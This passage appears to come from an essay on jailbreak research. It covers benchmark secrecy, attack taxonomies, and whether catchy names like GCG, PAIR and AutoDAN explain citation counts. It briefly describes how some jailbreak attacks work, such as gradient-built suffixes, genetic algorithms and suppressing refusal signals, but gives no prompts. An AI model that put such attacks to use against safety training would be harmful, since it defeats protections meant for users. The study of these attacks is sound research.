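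They don't disclose which attacks they used, or the prompts, templates, code and detailed settings. Publishing these could help people misuse models, and developers might train against the particular attacks in the test without making their models safer in general. Both are good reasons, especially for open models, which nobody can patch once people have downloaded them.

Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They suggest that the papers defined success differently or tested older models that were easier to attack. Fang and colleagues came close to published scores under the original settings, which fits that explanation. Because of the secrecy, readers can't tell which of the attacks Maple and colleagues tested fell short, so the finding doesn't correct any particular paper. Readers also can't check whether two attacks with different names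 performed alike.

The benchmark's taxonomy helps a little by making it easy to state which mechanisms a test covers. It has 17 mechanisms in eight categories, and each attack gets one label, for its dominant mechanism. The label for an attack that combines two known techniques therefore omits one of them. Hong and colleagues and Damianakis and Psounis allow several labels, which keeps such combinations visible.

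Maple and colleagues reserve the full evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers to allow outside checks. They propose confidential appendices, secure archives, third-party verification and timestamped submissions, which they say could "resolve disputes, and preserve researcher credit". They report that one member organization has reviewed the attack implementations so far.

A timestamp would show who had an attack by a given date. That would help most with unpublished attacks, since preprints already carry public dates. It could also help forum users, because the benchmark accepts community submissions and someone could register a prompt without spreading it. But a timestamp doesn't show that an idea is new. A reviewer would still have to compare the submission with earlier ones, and authors whose claim was rejected might not be allowed to see the attack that anticipated theirs.

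MLCommons could reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by naming each attack once it leaves the test set, along with its original paper and score. This would give attackers little help, because the attacks are already public. The inventors of the attacks would get credit, and readers could compare the original claims with the benchmark results.

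## Did citations reward the name or the substance?

Researchers mostly give credit by citing, so citation counts show whose work later authors thought worth mentioning. Iyer and colleagues found GCG in 376 of the 863 papers that mention a specific attack. GCG has a short name that fits easily into a results table, as do PAIR and AutoDAN, which often appear beside it, and these names may have helped the papers get cited.

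*Text and Team* (Graf-Vlachy, Graziotin and Wagner, 2022) describes citation as a process with two filters. A reader first has to notice a paper, often as one line in a list of search results, and then decide, after reading at least the abstract, whether to cite it. A coined name in the title could help a paper through the first filter. A name that appears only inside the paper, like GCG, can't help someone scanning titles notice it, but it makes the method easier to refer to afterward.

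### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare papers with and without coined names that are the same age and similar in content, while controlling for the authors' fame, the venue and whether the code is usable. Nobody seems to have published such a test for jailbreak papers.

These controls matter because the other differences can be much larger than any likely effect of a name. In *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023), average citations range from about 4 per paper at one conference to about 152 at SIGCOMM, a networking conference. At some conferences, a few highly cited papers pull the average far above the median, so a comparison of averages could depend on a single paper.

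Citation rates also vary by type of paper. *Authorship, titles and open access as drivers of citation performance in orthopaedics* found that the most-cited type of study, which pools results from trials of several treatments, received an average of 6.64 citations a year, against 0.77 for reports of individual cases. Jailbreak research includes surveys, benchmarks and attacks, so a test of whether names affect citations should compare papers of the same type.

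Dividing citations by a paper's age only partly corrects for when it appeared, because the number of papers that could cite it kept rising. Researchers published more than 250,000 papers about language models in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, nearly 50,000 of them on safety.

The test would also need a large sample. Suppose a paper can easily have three times as many citations as the median paper in its group, or a third as many. An 80% chance of detecting a 16% difference would then require about 1,000 named papers and 1,000 unnamed ones, while the same chance of detecting a doubling would require only about 50 of each. The 109 titles counted earlier from the *Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs* reading list, 35 of which open with a coined name, are barely enough to detect a doubling.

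Papers that change their names offer another test, because their content stays nearly the same. *JailbreakRadar* had a plain title for more than a year, then gained a coined one when it was published at a major conference. Publication there could raise citations by itself, so comparing its citation rate before and after wouldn't isolate the effect of the name. A better test would compare renamed papers with similar conference papers that kept their titles.

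### The nearest evidence: safety benchmarks

The closest existing study is *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, in which Chu and colleagues examined 31 safety benchmarks released between ChatGPT's launch and November 1, 2024. Twelve concern jailbreaks, 13 hallucination (when a model makes things up) and six prompt injection. They compared these with 382 other papers on the same topics, 246 of them about jailbreaks, from four public reading lists. Their main measure of adoption was citations per day, excluding self-citations.

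Benchmarks did not receive significantly more citations per day than the other papers, though their code received more GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects. Of the factors the researchers examined, the one most strongly linked to a benchmark's popularity was the h-index of its most prominent author, which is the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. Its rank correlation with citations per day was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. With only 31 benchmarks, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.85.

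This correlation could arise because fame brings citations or because prominent researchers do better work, and Chu and colleagues say that they can't separate the two explanations. Reverse causation is a smaller worry, because one popular benchmark can raise its author's h-index by at most one.

Benchmarks with code that ran also received significantly more citations per day than benchmarks without accessible code (p = 0.004). Two researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's code, giving up after four hours. Benchmarks with code that needed repairs did not receive significantly more citations than those without accessible code, but these groups contain only a handful of papers, so the test could have missed a real difference. Automated ratings of how well the code was written had no significant link with citations.

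Neither finding transfers directly to attacks, because people adopt a benchmark to run it but may cite an attack only for its idea. Code could still matter a good deal for attacks, since anyone who wants to use one as a baseline has to run it or rebuild it. Only 44% of the non-benchmark papers had an official public repository, compared with 87% of the benchmarks, so an attack with working code has fewer competitors for use as a baseline in later papers.

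Chu and colleagues tested eleven possible influences on adoption, including the number of authors, the ranking of their institutions and whether the paper had been formally published. They did not test names, but their study shows that any test of names would have to account for author prominence and code.

### Acronyms in medicine and software engineering

The best-known evidence that acronyms attract citations comes from medicine. In July 2006, Matthew Stanbrook, Peter Austin and Donald Redelmeier published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about 173 randomized trials of heart treatments. According to The Carlat Report, 59 of the trials had acronyms as names and received 13.8 citations a year, compared with 5.7 for the rest.

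However, the named trials were also larger, scored higher for their methods, and were four times as likely to have funding from the drug industry. Medpundit's *Art in Medicine* (2006) quotes the letter's conclusion, which allows that "exemplary investigators may generate both clever acronyms and important research". Chu and colleagues met the same problem with famous authors. Stanbrook and his colleagues still thought that the names might raise citations, and Science News' *Named medical trials garner extra attention* reports their worry that doctors might overlook unnamed trials in favour of named ones.

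Graf-Vlachy and colleagues expected the opposite in software engineering, because readers may not understand an acronym in a title or may take it as a sign of a narrow topic. They tested this on 16,131 articles published between 1990 and 2020 in 20 leading venues. They compared articles only with others from the same venue and year, and controlled for the number of authors, title length and several other features. Each acronym in a title was associated with about 17% fewer citations (plausible range roughly 7% to 26%).

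Each colon or dash in a title was associated with about 16% more citations, though the plausible range is 3% to 31%. Graf-Vlachy and colleagues expected this partly because a colon lets authors introduce "a potentially useful named artifact", as many jailbreak titles do.

The typical jailbreak title has both a colon, which the study linked to more citations, and an acronym, which it linked to fewer. If both results applied to jailbreak papers, a title that opens with a name in capitals, such as QROA, followed by a colon would receive about 4% fewer citations than a title with neither. A title that opens with DeepInception and a colon would receive 16% more, because the study counted only words written entirely in capitals as acronyms. These estimates are for software engineering papers, and the study did not separate invented names from ordinary technical abbreviations. It controlled for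 venue and year but not for author fame or usable code, and Graf-Vlachy and colleagues do not claim that titles cause the differences.

The findings may differ from those in medicine partly because a trial's acronym identifies one large study that many doctors will discuss, while an acronym in a software title may just be jargon. A name that stood out on a trial from the 1970s would also stand out less now, because acronyms in titles rose from 0.7 per 100 words in 1950 to 2.4 in 2019, according to *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*.

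Research on other features of titles is just as inconsistent. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022) reviews studies that link colons and hyphens to more citations in some samples and fewer in others. A study of 642,807 articles found that punctuation and symbols in titles were associated with more citations in clinical medicine and fewer in biology, with no significant difference in agriculture. *As a matter of colon* (Tan and Suk, 2023), a light-hearted study of astronomy papers, also found an advantage for colons.

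Names borrowed from fiction and psychology, like Agent Smith and Cognitive Overload, are closer to the playful titles that researchers have studied. Kousha and Thelwall cite work linking humor, metaphor and rarely used words to fewer citations, but *Pot, kettle* (2020) cites a study in which psychology articles with amusing titles received more citations. None of this research suggests that a catchy name reliably increases a paper's citations severalfold.

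### Small comparisons among jailbreak papers

Citation counts vary widely even among jailbreak papers whose attacks have names. Most of the 17 attacks in *JailbreakRadar* have coined names, yet the most-cited of them had 46 times as many citations as the least-cited. Merely having a name can't explain that spread, though a name might still have raised or lowered each count somewhat.

Judging the value of names from GCG and PAIR alone would also be misleading, because both are famous. Many named attacks attracted little attention, and Rangarajan and Krishnan found that other researchers rarely reuse most machine learning acronyms, so coining one is not enough to get an attack noticed.

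Specific pairs of papers would be more informative. The table shows four comparisons and what a difference in citations could reveal in each.

| Papers | How the names compare | What else differs | What a gap could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two AutoDANs | Identical | Method, authors and venue | The effect of everything except the name |
| AutoDAN (Liu, Xu and colleagues) and Cognitive Overload | Both names open the title | Method, and some of the authors | Whether having a name in the title is enough |
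| PAIR and TAP | Only TAP's title contains its name | TAP builds on PAIR and came later | Whether a named title can make up for a later start |
| AttnGCG and AmpleGCG, compared with I-GCG and *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* | Only the first two have a name in the title | Method, authors and venue | Whether a named title helps a variant of GCG |

To make these comparisons properly, we would need citation counts for all the papers from one database on one day, because free lists on the web disagree too much to mix. One manually maintained list of AI security papers, which added its GCG entry in April 2026, gives Zou and colleagues 890 citations, while an undated list gives them 112.

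Comparisons within a single list are safer, though still rough. Awesome AI Agents' undated profile of Nan Xu, a researcher who worked on both papers, shows 698 citations for AutoDAN and 101 for *Cognitive Overload*. Both papers date from 2023 and both titles begin with the attack's name, so something else must explain the sevenfold gap. "AutoDAN" might be a better name, since it refers to a prompt that many people already knew. But the two attacks also work differently, and AutoDAN became a standard baseline.

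The hand-kept list shows only 230 citations for the same AutoDAN paper by Liu, Xu and colleagues, about a quarter of the number it shows for GCG. AutoDAN is well behind on this list even though its title includes the method's name and GCG's doesn't. This is weak evidence, because GCG came out two months earlier and the list may have recorded the two counts on different days.

### Two AutoDANs and one name

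The two AutoDAN papers would make the cleanest comparison, because their shared name can't explain a difference in citations. Liu, Xu and colleagues posted theirs on October 3, 2023, and it later appeared at ICLR 2024. Zhu and colleagues posted theirs on October 23, and it later appeared at COLM 2024, a conference on language models. A large gap in citations would have to come from the methods, the venues, the authors, the code or the 20-day lead.

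The shared name also makes the citations less trustworthy. *The Dark Side of Trust* (2024) describes AutoDAN as a gradient-based method that produces readable suffixes, which fits Zhu and colleagues' attack. In the next sentence, it describes AutoDAN as using a hierarchical genetic algorithm, which fits the attack by Liu, Xu and colleagues. Both sentences cite the same single reference, so whichever paper it points to receives credit for a mixture of the two attacks.

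A mix-up of this kind probably favors whichever paper is already better known, because a hurried author will find that one first. The gap between the two citation counts would then grow for a reason unrelated to either method. Someone comparing the counts could check a sample of the citing passages to see which attack each one describes.

### Why GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN became standard

If names explain little of the difference between attacks, something else must explain why a few from 2023 became standard. Researchers seldom say why they chose their baselines, but *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which collected jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations, gives its reasons. Its researchers used PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG because these had open-source code and ranked highly on HarmBench. They considered TAP a strong baseline but left it out because they had limited computing power and it was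 "a very similar extension of PAIR".

These reasons are practical, and they fit the finding that papers with runnable code tend to be cited more. The omission of TAP shows how an earlier attack can remain a baseline when a later one is nearly alike and there is room for only one, even if the later one does slightly better. In *JailbreakRadar*, TAP and PAIR had almost the same average success rate without defenses, so leaving TAP out probably made little difference. However, researchers would be unlikely to admit choosing a baseline for its catchy name, so their stated reasons can't rule that out.

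Inclusion in a benchmark strengthens the same advantage. HarmBench appeared in early 2024, so its original ranking could only include attacks that existed by then. JailbreakBench, another widely cited benchmark, stores responses from five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, so other researchers can compare results without running the attacks again. Chao and Robey worked on both PAIR and JailbreakBench. PAIR was already well known, which was a good reason to include it, but researchers who help build a benchmark are well placed to keep attention on their own methods.

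The other attacks in JailbreakBench suggest that a coined name is not essential. One of them is labeled "prompt with random search". It appears to be the attack that *JailbreakRadar* labels LAA, and the paper that introduced it has no coined name in its title. Benchmark builders can supply a label when a method lacks one. Andriushchenko, the paper's first author, also helped build JailbreakBench.

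GCG also had a real claim to be first. Gray Swan's *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account by some of GCG's inventors, credits their 2023 paper with the first automated adversarial attack on safety-trained chatbots. Zou and colleagues claimed less in the paper itself. But developers had to respond to an automated attack that worked on commercial models, whatever the method was called.

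GCG had publicity and well-known authors as well as priority. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* described the attack to a general audience under a headline that mentioned the vulnerability but not the acronym. Two of the inventors, Nicholas Carlini and Zico Kolter, were already prominent in research on attacks against image classifiers. It is impossible to tell from this one paper how many of its citations came from each of these advantages.

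### Citations out of habit

Once an attack becomes a standard baseline, it collects citations almost automatically. The baselines in *The Dark Side of Trust* include GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception and ArtPrompt. Researchers were still using the first three two years later, in October 2026. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) mentions all three in its short history of jailbreaking but none of GCG's named variants. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses the three attacks to study how models recognize and refuse harmful requests.

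In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, GCG had a lower success rate than attacks that did more to suppress the model's internal refusal signals. It was still useful for comparing how different kinds of attack affect those signals. A citation like this may only mean that readers expect to see GCG, and it doesn't mean that GCG is the best attack available.

Variants also add to the original's citation count. A paper that improves on GCG almost always has to cite it and usually tests against it. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes GCG as one of the most popular automated jailbreaks before presenting its own improvement. When a variant takes a name like AttnGCG, later authors who mention it also repeat the original's name. A short name may help most here, though only after the attack has become well known for other reasons.

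Because of these habits, a high citation count doesn't measure how much other researchers learned from a paper. A better measure would separate citations that only list an attack or run it as a baseline from those that use its idea. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* contains both kinds. It lists GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN as earlier attacks, but it cites *Jailbroken*, which has no acronym, for an explanation of why models are vulnerable.
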